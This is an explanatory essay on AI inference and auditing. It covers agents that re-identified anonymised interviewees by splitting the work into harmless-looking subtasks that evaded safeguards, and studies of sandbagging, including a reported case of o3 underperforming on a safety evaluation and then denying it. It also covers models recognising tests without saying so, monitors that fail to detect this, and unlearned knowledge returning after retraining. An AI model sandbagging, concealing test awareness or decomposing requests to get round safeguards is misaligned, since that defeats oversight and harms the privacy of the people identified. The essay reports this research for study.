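New mathematics is an extreme case. In an ordinary office, the pieces of a secret are in different reports, and a model that reads them all might put them together. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested whether models can combine scattered facts in this way, using harmless tasks as a control for an experiment on harmful ones. They split each task into fragments, none of which stated the whole, and inserted them at random points in the text of a book. The longest texts had 64,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. They then asked the model, in neutral terms, to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts.

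The researchers split the tasks into fragments in three ways. In the simplest, one fragment might give an action and another its object. In the second, three fragments formed a chain, and the model needed each to understand the next. The third used four fragments, two of which pointed to a linking idea that none of them named. In an invented example, two fragments might describe something that hangs on hinges and is between the lane and the lawn, while the other two give the task, a new coat of paint, and the color, green. The model has to work out that the thing is a garden gate.

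OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, reconstructed the harmless task every time in eight of the nine combinations of method and text length. In the ninth, with two fragments hidden in the longest text, it succeeded in 95 per cent of cases. Fu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two other models. Oddly, gpt-oss-20b did worse when a single fragment stated the whole task, succeeding in 95 per cent of cases with no surrounding text and 75 per cent with the longest text. Perhaps one sentence in a novel is easier to miss than several related ones.

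These results are far better than when models had to combine facts learned in training without writing anything down. GPT-3.5 also failed to identify Paris when given 200 distances in its context, but its testers didn't let it write out any reasoning. The models in the newer experiment could reason at length before answering.

The test was still easier than working from a real archive. The researchers told the model that there was a procedure to find, and the fragments contained everything it needed. An analyst's library might hold thousands of reports on the same subject, many of them wrong or out of date, with one essential piece missing. The percentages for gpt-oss-20b are all multiples of five, which suggests that the researchers used only about 20 tasks in each setting.

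### Putting names to anonymous interviews

An agent with web access can search for information it needs but wasn't shown. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes a study by Li (2026) in which such agents linked anonymised interviews to particular people. The agents split the work into smaller tasks that each looked harmless, and the safeguards against identifying people didn't stop them.

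Invented numbers show why harmless searches can be enough. Suppose an interviewed scientist mentions her field, an unusual instrument and a recent move from Canada to Portugal. There are a million scientists she could be. One in 500 works in her field, one in 50 of those uses the instrument, and one in 40 of the remainder has made such a move:

1,000,000 / (500 × 50 × 40) = 1

A model could work out who she is without searching for her identity directly. One search could find papers from the field, another could find laboratories that own the instrument, and a third could find a staff page that mentions Canada. A log of these searches would look like careful, ordinary research.

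Latanya Sweeney used the same principle to identify the governor of Massachusetts, but her three facts were easy to compare between files. An agent can find identifying details in someone's rambling account of a working day, then do the same with the next interview. Tallam gives no success rate for Li's agents, so the account shows that re-identification can happen but not how often.

Tallam calls the general problem aggregation inference, which is closely related to the aggregation problem in older databases. A system may check that each agent is entitled to each source without establishing whether the user is entitled to the combined answer. Information can leak this way without an attacker or a dishonest employee. An assistant could reveal the pilot's pregnancy simply by writing the flight dispatcher a helpful summary of a personnel file and a medical file. In another study that Tallam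 cites, researchers deliberately exploited this problem by dividing a legitimate request into harmless-looking subtasks, which together broke security policy in 71 per cent of attempts across 14 business scenarios.

### Where experts are still ahead

Models can give up too early on problems they are able to solve. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted the prompts that Anthropic's researchers used in their work on HAWK and AES. In one, the researchers complain that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". In others, they insist that the model keep to the original targets and find something worth publishing. The researchers mostly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and later verified the results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. They also judged that the problem was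 worth more effort, a judgement an experienced scientist normally makes without being told.

People also chose what to look for in each of these cases. Somebody asked about the seeds, and somebody told gpt-oss-20b that there was a procedure to describe. Georgy Flyorov noticed the missing papers on fission without any such instruction, but none of the cases here shows a model noticing unprompted that there is a secret to find. If models do need a prompt, that protects an organisation only from incidental discoveries, since an adversary can tell an agent to look for secrets in everything it reads.

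Checking an answer can be harder than finding it. A wrong theory of the NSA's seeds fails immediately because it doesn't reproduce the 40 characters. But several names may fit the clues about an interviewee equally well, and confirming the right one may take someone who knows the person. Models have the clearest advantage where a program can test each guess, because they can then make many guesses without a person's help.

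Some secrets can't be inferred because they were chosen at random. The NSA's seeds looked arbitrary, but a clock and a standard program had produced them. If the NSA had made them by rolling dice, no model could have recovered the rolls that came before them. The codeword GRANITE is safe for the same reason, as long as whoever chose it did so at random.

### What an attempt costs

In most of these cases, competent people could have done what the models did, but much more slowly. The withheld weaknesses may be an exception, since they have always existed and the companies present them as newly found, but outsiders can't judge that without the details. Even a difference in time and effort matters, because need-to-know relied on inference being slow and rare.

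Suppose a company's secret is worth $50,000 to a competitor, and a careful search of open material has a 1 in 20 chance of revealing it. An attempt is then worth $2,500 on average. If the search takes an analyst two months and costs $20,000, the competitor won't try. If an agent no cleverer than the analyst can make the attempt for $100 with the same chance of success, the competitor will try, and will probably target other companies too. Attempts on 1,000 such secrets would cost $100,000 and yield about 50 secrets, worth $2.5 million in total.

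Costs vary widely. The two attacks in July cost roughly $100,000 each in computing, The Decoder reports. That is a small sum for a government but far too much for someone curious about a colleague's salary. The search for the origin of the seeds took half an hour and was probably much cheaper. Neither figure includes what the company spent on problems its models didn't solve, and the cost of the attacks also excludes the researchers' time.

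The secrets most exposed as inference becomes easier may therefore be minor ones that nobody used to try to work out. A company's supplier list, travel bookings and job advertisements might together reveal a planned merger. Until now, such a plan may have stayed secret mainly because nobody would spend a fortnight comparing these records.

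## How can anyone check what a model knows?

Security officers can't observe what an analyst knows directly, so they infer it from records and interviews. The log of the GRANITE files she opened shows the most the organisation could have given her. To find out what she concluded from them, an investigator can interview her, talk to her colleagues and check her debts and foreign contacts for reasons to lie. The investigator also knows roughly how much people remember of a report after a year and how long they take to work out something that wasn't in it.

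A training corpus limits what a model has read, but not what it concluded. A model also has no colleagues or bank statements to check, so auditors have to test the model itself. They can ask it questions, look for better prompts, train it further, examine its internal calculations or trace its answers back to training documents. These methods are all better at showing that a model knows something than at showing that it doesn't.

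### A history test for a model from 1913

*A Language Model from 1913* shows how little a low score can prove about what a model knows. The paper, from June 2026, presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained only on text from 1700 to 1913. To check whether later text had slipped in, its developers took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured the model's surprise at each event and found that it rose around the cutoff, as with talkie, while a modern model showed no such rise. This suggests that the training data mostly excluded later text, but an average can't show whether text about a few later events was included.

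The developers therefore also asked the model what each event was and when it happened. They dropped questions that gave away the year and questions that a modern Google model could not answer, which left 576 events from before the cutoff and 1,168 from after it. Strict scoring required the right year and some correct information not in the question, while looser scoring ignored the year.

The version of TypewriterLM that did best under strict scoring got one later event right (0.1 per cent), or seven (0.6 per cent) under looser scoring. But it also got only 6.2 per cent of the events it was supposed to know right under strict scoring, and 20.3 per cent under looser scoring. A model that fails on most events from its own period would probably fail on most leaked ones too. If it recalls both kinds equally well, we can estimate that about 16 events leaked (1 / 0.062) using the strict scores,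 or about 34 (7 / 0.203) using the looser ones. The true number may be higher, since a leaked event may appear in only one stray volume and so be harder to recall. An earlier model, TimeCapsuleLLM, got no later events right on this test, but under strict scoring it got none from its own period right either.

The developers traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running series of publications. The library data gave the year each series began, so later volumes passed the date filter. They say they cannot rule out further leakage. The test covers only events, and they note that modern social values could also have leaked and would be much harder to detect.

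Some of the low scores came from a lack of practice at answering questions. Before fine-tuning, TypewriterLM got 0.9 per cent of the events before 1913 right under strict scoring and 6.1 per cent under looser scoring. Fine-tuning on about a thousand questions and answers raised these figures to 3.6 and 20.5 per cent. The developers had written the answers almost entirely in words taken from pre-1913 passages, and a thousand short examples are unlikely to have covered many of the 576 events. Most of the knowledge behind the higher scores was presumably already in the weights but not detected by the earlier test.

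### Secrets that researchers planted

Elicitation means trying to get a model to reveal what it knows. To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose secret they already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made three kinds of model with planted secrets. For one kind, they fine-tuned a small Google model on personal questions, such as questions about health, with answers that always suited a user of one gender. None of the training text stated the gender, so the model had to infer it. The researchers also trained the model to deny knowing the gender when asked, which made it like an insider who has worked something out and keeps it secret.

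They then tried various techniques on each model and gave the results to a second, smaller model, which had to guess the secret. They expected direct questions to reveal little because they had trained the models to resist them. In the techniques that worked best, they wrote the start of a text and had the model continue it, so it was not simply answering a question. These techniques may have worked best because the secrecy training applied mainly to the model's usual role as an assistant.

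This was much easier than a real audit because the researchers told the second model what kind of secret to look for, and in the gender experiment it had only two answers to choose from. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular secret doesn't know what text to begin. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment likewise had to work out which questions to ask.

### Failing a test on purpose

A model can deliberately do worse on a test than it could, much as a conscript might misread an eye chart to avoid the army. AI researchers call this sandbagging. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, gave Llama 3.3 a thousand multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The model got 58.6 per cent right normally and 15.6 per cent when told to underperform.

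Random guessing on these four-option questions would score about 25 per cent, and over a thousand questions it would almost never score as low as 15.6 per cent. A score that low is evidence of knowledge, because the model has to recognise right answers to avoid so many of them. Hidden knowledge would be much harder to detect if the model scored about 25 per cent, as guessing would.

The researchers tried to undo the underperformance by adding text to the prompt that suggested real use. This recovered 83 per cent of the lost accuracy, bringing the score to about 51 per cent. They also tried changing the model's internal activity while it answered, which recovered at most 25 per cent of the loss, for a score of about 26 per cent. One of the more effective internal changes, involving a feature for Japanese emoticons, recovered over a fifth of the loss. Emoticons have no obvious connection to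 hiding knowledge of virology, so some of these changes may simply have disrupted the instruction to underperform.

Llama underperformed because it was instructed to, and a further instruction mostly restored its performance. That might be harder to do with a model that underperformed for reasons of its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), evaluated ten detection methods on models trained to underperform, and warns that these models may be easier to detect than ones that sandbag without such training. A model of the latter kind might adapt to detection attempts. It might also have no internal representation of itself as holding back, in which case a search for deceptive intent would find nothing.

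It is unclear how often models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being told to. AISI reported no evidence of spontaneous sandbagging in its December 2025 trends report, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). But Cywiński and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which OpenAI's model o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation, then denied it when asked.

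### Further training as a probe

An auditor can fine-tune a copy of a model on one part of a subject and test it on another. If the score jumps after a few examples, the model probably knew the subject already, because a few examples contain too little to teach it. If the score barely moves after long training, as with the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, the model more likely lacks the knowledge. A score that stays low through training is stronger evidence of this than a single low score, because a model that was hiding its knowledge would have to keep hiding it while training rewarded correct answers.

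But this method can also produce false positives. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that methods based on elicitation flagged models that were not underperforming. A model that is merely unfamiliar with a test's format will improve with practice, as TypewriterLM did. A very capable model might also work out the rest of the subject from the examples, in which case it would have gained the knowledge from the audit itself.

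### Reading the internal numbers

As a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. To use a fact, the model has to represent it somewhere in these activations, so in principle an auditor could find it there regardless of what the model writes. While the model with the planted gender was writing that it had no information about the user's gender, tools that translate activations into words gave strong signs of "female". Cywiński and colleagues chose that example for its clarity, but such tools consistently helped the second model guess the secrets, though less than the best prompts did.

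A linear probe is a simpler tool. The researcher averages the activations from each of two kinds of text, subtracts one average from the other, and scores new activations along the resulting direction. Nguyen and colleagues used this to separate test prompts from prompts in real use. Given one of each, their probe ranked the pair correctly about 82 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for a rule based on prompt length. The activations therefore contain information about whether a prompt looks like a test, but this doesn't establish whether the model recognised test prompts as tests or used that information.

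Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. They trained a model from the Qwen family to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave this recognition out of its written reasoning. When told that it belonged to a fictional family of models with this habit, the model added the sign to nearly all its answers on a general-knowledge exam and to about 15 per cent of its answers in real users' conversations. The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the activations that came before it, using ten linear probes, 22 readings from a tool that translates activations into words, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods consistently beat chance.

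Nguyen and colleagues compared their probe's output with the source of each prompt, whereas Donnelly and colleagues compared theirs with the model's reaction on each occasion. The second comparison is harder but closer to what an auditor needs. Donnelly and colleagues considered their case easy in several respects, because the model relied on conspicuous clues. A tool's failure to find knowledge is evidence that the model lacks it only if the tool reliably finds such knowledge when it is there. An auditor also can't build a probe for a conclusion that nobody has thought of.

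### Tracing an answer to its documents

Just as investigators can trace a leaked report through an access log, auditors can use influence functions to estimate which training documents shaped an answer. Ideally, the auditor would retrain the model without each document in turn and see how the answer changed. That would take millions of training runs, so researchers estimate the effect with a formula:

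influence of document d on answer a = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(d) lists how much a slight change in each weight changes the training penalty on the document, and g(a) does the same for the answer. If lowering the penalty on the document and on the answer requires similar changes to the weights, training on the document probably made the answer more likely. H⁻¹ accounts for some combinations of weights affecting the penalty more than others. The formula assumes the model was trained until no small change to its weights would improve it, which is rarely true of language models. H is also far too large to compute in full, so researchers approximate it.

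Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested three such approximations in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and asked them for facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer above all the others, about 32 options on average, in three different wordings. They considered only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training text.

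For each fact a model had learned, researchers removed every sentence that contained both names in the fact. They also removed sentences that contained only one of the names, unless that name was very common. Then they trained a new model on the remaining text. Accuracy fell only from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent with a corpus of openly licensed text, and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent with Wikipedia.

These small drops are net figures that combine larger losses with gains. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 of 3,221 facts right. The filtered model got 261 of those wrong, but got about 158 right that the full model had got wrong. It therefore still knew, or appeared to know, about 400 (60 per cent) of the facts the full model had learned, without the sentences that most directly supported them.

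One explanation is that the filtered model inferred these facts from other text. Suppose someone asks the model which country a man called Kowalski was born in. Even if it has never read about him, it can guess Poland from the surname, and that guess would often be right. An investigator would call this an inference if a person did it.

Another explanation is that neither model knew the facts well. Even the full model missed four fifths of the facts, though its training data mentioned the two names in each fact together at least ten times. A model guessing at random would almost never be right in all three wordings, but a model that gives the same answer to every similar question could be. For example, a model that always answers "London" when asked where an English writer was born will be right in every wording for writers born there. The filtered model's gains also suggest shallow knowledge.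 Sindlinger and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer learns about Warsaw. It stops giving Warsaw as the capital of other countries, so it can correctly answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic.

The filter may also have missed sentences that used unusual forms of a name. But filtering worked much better on some points of grammar. When the researchers removed sentences with words like "anymore" in their usual negative contexts, accuracy on that point fell from 86 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This makes it less likely that missed sentences explain the whole result for facts.

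Habits and loose associations probably explain more of the models' right answers than reasoning does, because these models were tiny and other small models have been bad at combining facts. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would use facts that run against the usual pattern, such as a person with the Polish surname Kowalski who was born in Peru, because a model could not get these right by habit. Under either explanation, a model may still give the right answer after a developer deletes the sentences that state it from the training data, so a right answer does not prove to an auditor that a forbidden document was left in.

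The influence functions gave mixed results. For facts from Wikipedia, the most consistent of the three methods listed ten sentences as most influential for each answer. Only 19 per cent of these sentences contained both names, while 66 per cent contained just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Such fragments may have shaped the answer, but an investigator looking for the source of a secret would learn little from them. Influence functions also start from an answer the auditor already has, so they can't reveal what else the model has learned.

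### Recognising the test

An analyst usually knows when an investigator is interviewing her, and the investigator allows for it. A tester who wants to see how a model normally behaves has to hope that it doesn't recognise the test. AISI had this problem when testing whether two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research. Neither model tried to on its own initiative, but AISI couldn't rule out that recognising the evaluation had changed their behaviour.

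When a model recognises a test and behaves well, testers can't easily tell whether it would also behave well if it didn't suspect a test. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested can mislead. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's comparison of two earlier Claude models. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 recognised tests 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5 per cent. But unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so someone who counted only those would have thought the newer model was less aware. Asking can also mislead because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the question itself suggests a test.

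Researchers know much less about how awareness changes behaviour. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, it found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Some experiments on other models changed their behaviour on safety tests by strengthening or weakening their awareness, but one on open models found small effects at most.

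A model may undermine an audit of its knowledge by recognising an exam on hazardous biology and failing it on purpose. Realistic questions may make the exam harder to recognise. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classed 94 per cent of the prompts in a set about sandbagging as test-like, but only 37 per cent in another set, perhaps because the second set's short entries resembled real situations. However, a realistic exam on a dangerous subject is hard to write because few ordinary users ask long series of questions about topics such as pathogens.

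### What an auditor can do only to a model

In other ways, a model is much easier to audit than a person. If an investigator keeps asking the analyst the same question, she will remember her earlier answers, but an auditor can ask a model the same question in 500 separate sessions that all start from the same state. If the model reveals a hidden fact in only 1 per cent of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the probability that it reveals the fact at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. The auditor still has to recognise the true answer among the others, which is easy if it is a password that opens a file but hard if it is a claim that nobody can check.

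Auditors can also copy a model, which allows experiments that nobody could do with people. They can fine-tune one copy, disrupt the activations of another and delete both afterwards without affecting the original. Developers can also train two models that differ only in their training data, as Sindlinger and colleagues did. An agency can't make the same comparison with people, because it has no way to produce two analysts who differ only in whether they have read the GRANITE files.

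Outside auditors often can't use all these advantages. Cywiński and colleagues note that before a model's release, most outside auditors can only send it text and read its replies. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to counter its awareness of being tested, whether or not the model mentions it. How much that access would help depends on the tools for reading activations, which have performed poorly so far.

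The advantages of resetting and copying also depend on the weights staying fixed after release. AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes fixed weights as current practice. If a model kept learning after release, the auditor's copy would soon differ from the one in use.

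## Can knowledge be taken back from a model or a person?

Suppose an audit shows that a model has knowledge its owner doesn't want it to have. The owner can tell the model to act as if it lacked that knowledge, or try to remove it. Only the first option is possible with the analyst. When the security officer read her out of GRANITE, he closed her access to the files, but she still remembered some of what was in them, so keeping the secret depended on her conduct.

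### What holds a person who already knows

In *Preventing Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Information or Controlled Unclassified Information* (2013), the Department of Defense tells departing staff that they have a "life-long obligation" to protect secrets. Before they leave, they sign a debriefing statement on the same form as their nondisclosure agreement. They must submit for review anything they want to publish about their government service, and violations can lead to criminal, civil or administrative action. A departing analyst also faces informal pressures. She may want another job that needs a clearance, her friends may work in the same field, and she may think she ought to keep her word.

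These pressures don't stop every leak. In May 2026 the Trump administration proposed a nondisclosure agreement for new and existing employees across the federal government, as Hsu (2026) reported in *To stop leaks, the Trump administration wants federal workers to sign NDAs*. In August the Pentagon gave staff polygraph tests after news reports that the military was running low on missiles. The public learned of the tests because officials told the New York Times about them, according to Mediaite's *Leakers Tell New York Times the Pentagon Administered Polygraph Tests*.

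### Secrets that anyone else may read

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the NSA. Anyone with an internet connection could read them, but the Department of Defense forbade its employees and contractors to open or download such documents on its unclassified computers. Its *Notice to DoD Employees and Contractors on Protecting Classified Information* (2013) required staff who came across one by accident to report it to a security manager. Staff who looked for leaked secrets, acknowledged that they were accurate or passed them on would face sanctions. After another large leak in 2023, the Department of Defense (2023) told staff not to download documents with classified markings from unclassified websites, "either from home or work".

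The rule doesn't stop adversaries from reading the leaked documents. The Atlantic's *Don't Read This If You Have a Security Clearance*, an essay by a Johns Hopkins professor who opposes the rule, grants that parts of it make sense. An official who denies one item in a leak implicitly confirms the others, and the government doesn't want leakers to be able to declassify documents by publishing them. The 2023 memo adds that the files may contain malicious code.

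The professor describes how far people go to comply. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. The Pentagon's network defenders had to watch for attacks with these tools but were officially not allowed to look at them. One security company gave leaked American documents to its British analysts and leaked British documents to its American ones. Some students limited how much news they read and worried about assigned books that used still-classified documents. They feared that reading leaks would hurt their chances of getting a security clearance later, although the Pentagon's rule does not mention students. A colleague who followed the war in Ukraine turned down a leaked report on Vladimir Putin's health, saying, "I'm not supposed to be looking at these things."

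He could have read the report, and probably nobody would have found out. But he recognised what kind of document it was, knew the rule and chose to obey it. These are anecdotes from one critic, so we can't tell from them how many cleared staff read the leaks anyway.

### What could replace the penalties?

People can face legal penalties for what they do, at least in theory. Martin and Mercer think it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI system accountable, and they find no agreement on who should be accountable instead. The threat of a penalty deters people only if they foresee the penalty, want to avoid it and think they are likely to be caught. It isn't obvious that a model told to keep a secret meets any of these conditions.

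Training is the nearest substitute for the legal penalties that deter a human insider. A developer can penalise answers that reveal a subject, just as pretraining penalises bad predictions, until the model refuses to give them. But this penalty is a number used to adjust the weights, and the adjustment ends before anyone uses the model. The result is more like a habit than a promise, and it may fail when a user words a request in a way the training didn't cover. Legal liability can give the developer a reason to be careful without giving the model one.

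Telling a model to ignore what it knows takes even less work, and it is the closest equivalent of the Pentagon's rule. Researchers have tested such instructions because they want to measure how well models forecast. A forecasting test on past events is fair only if the model hasn't read what happened or can set that knowledge aside.

### Telling a model that its memory ends in 2018

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models that their memory ended on the last day of a given year. They instructed the models to assume they had never learned anything later, even if it seemed obvious. The researchers then asked three kinds of question.

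| What the question concerned | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that later changed (675 questions) | Who is president of the United States, as of 2022? | 82.5 per cent |
| A word with a new meaning (303) | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0 per cent |
| Something that a later event affected (689) | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018? | 19.2 per cent |

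For the first and third kinds, the model chose between two answers, and the researchers counted a success if the instruction made it switch from its usual answer. For words, they counted a success if the model's definition moved closer to the old meaning.

The right answer to the Olympics question is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games by a year. But the question doesn't mention the pandemic, and the model has read many times that the Games took place in 2021, so it can give that year without drawing on anything about Covid. To comply, it would have to notice that the 2021 date resulted from something it must ignore, and then work out what people expected in 2018. The analyst would have a similar problem if her new office asked for an assessment that made no use of GRANITE. She could leave out what the files said, but she might not know which of her opinions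 came from them.

Models trained to reason at length did much better on these indirect questions, which supports this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71 per cent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51 per cent, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for two ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also suggest that some training text has no dates, and that the models had not been trained to follow such an instruction.

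In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (June 2026) got better results by having the model restate its cutoff in a sentence, then recall relevant facts from before that date, with their years, and then answer. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5 to 66.4 per cent. Telling it only to think step by step lowered the share to 25.1 per cent, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2025, because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model got right when it had no cutoff.

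They also collected 900 historical events, from the 13th century onwards, whose dates Llama 3.3 knew. They set its cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The model correctly answered "no" 72 per cent of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5 per cent with both extra steps. So even with the better prompt, about one answer in ten revealed the fact that the question directly asked about. The test may also overstate how well the method works, because "no" was right under every cutoff. Anything that made the model more likely to say no would have raised its score, whether or not it could control what it knew.

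### Clean reasoning and leaked knowledge

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares pretended ignorance with real ignorance. The researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments, 201 of them settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 and to give a probability of yes for each question. They scored each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25, and a forecast of 90 per cent for an event that happens scores 0.01.

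If the instruction had stopped the models from using outcomes learned in training, they should have performed about equally well on both groups of questions. It removed only 48 per cent of the difference. It worked best on business questions (91 per cent) and worst on politics (33 per cent). Li and colleagues attribute the politics result to heavy press coverage of events such as elections.

The later questions might have been harder. To check this, the researchers looked at questions from the last three months of 2024, a period that DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered and GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead on questions whose outcomes neither model could know. DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions therefore most likely came from leaked knowledge.

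The most worrying result for an auditor is that models trained to reason at length benefited more from forbidden knowledge than the others did, even though 98.8 per cent of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. The gap between the two groups of questions was 0.097 for these models and 0.067 for the others. The omission need not involve deceit. People who know how an election ended also tend to find the winner's advantages more striking, and they can list those advantages without mentioning the result.

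This test measures something different from the Olympics question, on which reasoning models succeeded, so the two results need not conflict. On the Olympics question, a model can deliberately switch between two answers once it has worked out what it must ignore, whereas a forecast can move by a few percentage points without any step in the reasoning looking wrong. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry was closer to the forecasting case. A transit system instructed to ignore information about its judges might never mention them and still produce the tidy maps they like.

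Finance researchers have tried an approach between telling a model not to use knowledge and removing that knowledge. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) look for a prompt that brings out a model's memory of how share prices moved, then weaken its influence as the model answers. For the model it affected most, this corrected the average return on past data by 67.1 per cent. Results for 2025, which the models could not have memorised, changed little in the three larger models. The method leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it helps only while the owner controls how the model runs.

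### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning is meant to change the weights themselves. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts them to make "Baghdad" less likely after "The capital of Iraq is", which is the reverse of what pretraining does. A common alternative called RMU pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern whenever the text concerns the unwanted subject, and is designed to leave it unchanged otherwise. Either method can take a tiny fraction of the computation used for pretraining.

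A model can fail a test because of damage anywhere between the stored knowledge and the answer. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a little further training can repair the damage much faster than the model could learn the subject from nothing. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger as evidence that further training often recovers what unlearning suppressed. They also cite researchers who recovered it just by rewording the question.

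Their own experiment from December 2025 gave the same result. They used RMU to suppress biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia, then trained it on biology again. Within 50 steps it could predict biology articles as well as a model that had never unlearned anything.

### Putting a subject where it can be cut out

Shilov and colleagues wanted to make the deletion easier by deciding in advance where the model would store the knowledge. They reserved roughly 2 to 3 per cent of the weights in the main components of each layer for biology. How they trained the model on a text then depended on how a classifier had labelled it.

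1. When the text was about biology, the algorithm worked out adjustments for all the weights but applied only those for the reserved ones.
2. When the text was clearly about something else, the algorithm set the reserved weights to zero for the moment, so that the others learned to manage without them.
3. When the label was uncertain, training went on as usual.
4. At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

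This method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights have begun to represent biology, they are active when the model trains on an unlabelled page about cells, so most of the adjustments are still made to them. The researchers measured the effect by trying to remove Spanish from another small model, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, all of which a filter with the same labels would have let the model learn from. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount.

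Relearning biology was also slow, taking 350 steps, seven times as many as after RMU. But models trained on filtered text needed 325 to 350 steps, so the method's main advantage over filtering is that it is less affected by bad labels. The method takes about 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general knowledge, but the developer gets two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and one with the reserved weights deleted.

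The method is still very different from how security officers read someone out. As with a filter, the developer has to choose the subject before training. The largest model had 254 million weights, and biology made up nearly 4 per cent of its training text, probably far more than a truly hazardous subject would. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, because the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous skills.

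### Training against a subject from the start

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during pretraining. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which repeatedly made the model worse at predicting medical text while it learned everything else. Their models had between 113 million and about 1 billion weights.

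They tested how long the ignorance lasted by training each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The table gives the results for the largest model size. The middle column shows how far each model's penalty on correct answers to medical questions exceeded the unfiltered model's before any relearning.

| Method | Extra penalty on medical answers | Tokens needed to relearn |
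|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression throughout pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Relearning medicine therefore took over 20 times as much training after suppression during pretraining as after filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model and grew with each increase in model size, though the researchers changed some settings for the largest. Performance on general text fell very little. Answers about biology got worse, somewhat more than with document filtering but less than with token filtering.

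The absolute numbers are less impressive. Two million tokens is about 20 books, or 0.010 per cent of what the model read in pretraining, and every method in the table failed during the researchers' attacks. When tested on medical questions rather than medical papers, the token-filtered model resisted relearning only as well as the suppressed one by the end of a longer attack. The counts also depend heavily on the test. A filtered model in the Wikipedia experiment needed at least 85 million tokens to relearn biology, while Glarou and Jaggi's needed 100,000 to relearn medicine. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the training settings that would restore each model fastest, which may explain part of the difference. Comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between the two, and neither experiment tested models as large as those people now use.

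The table also shows that a test can make a model look more ignorant than it is. The model treated with RMU did worst on medical questions, yet it relearned the subject with about a fourteenth of the text that the suppressed model needed. Glarou and Jaggi saw something similar when they let ordinary training and suppression share a running record of recent adjustments. The resulting models seemed to know far less about medicine, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of relearning.

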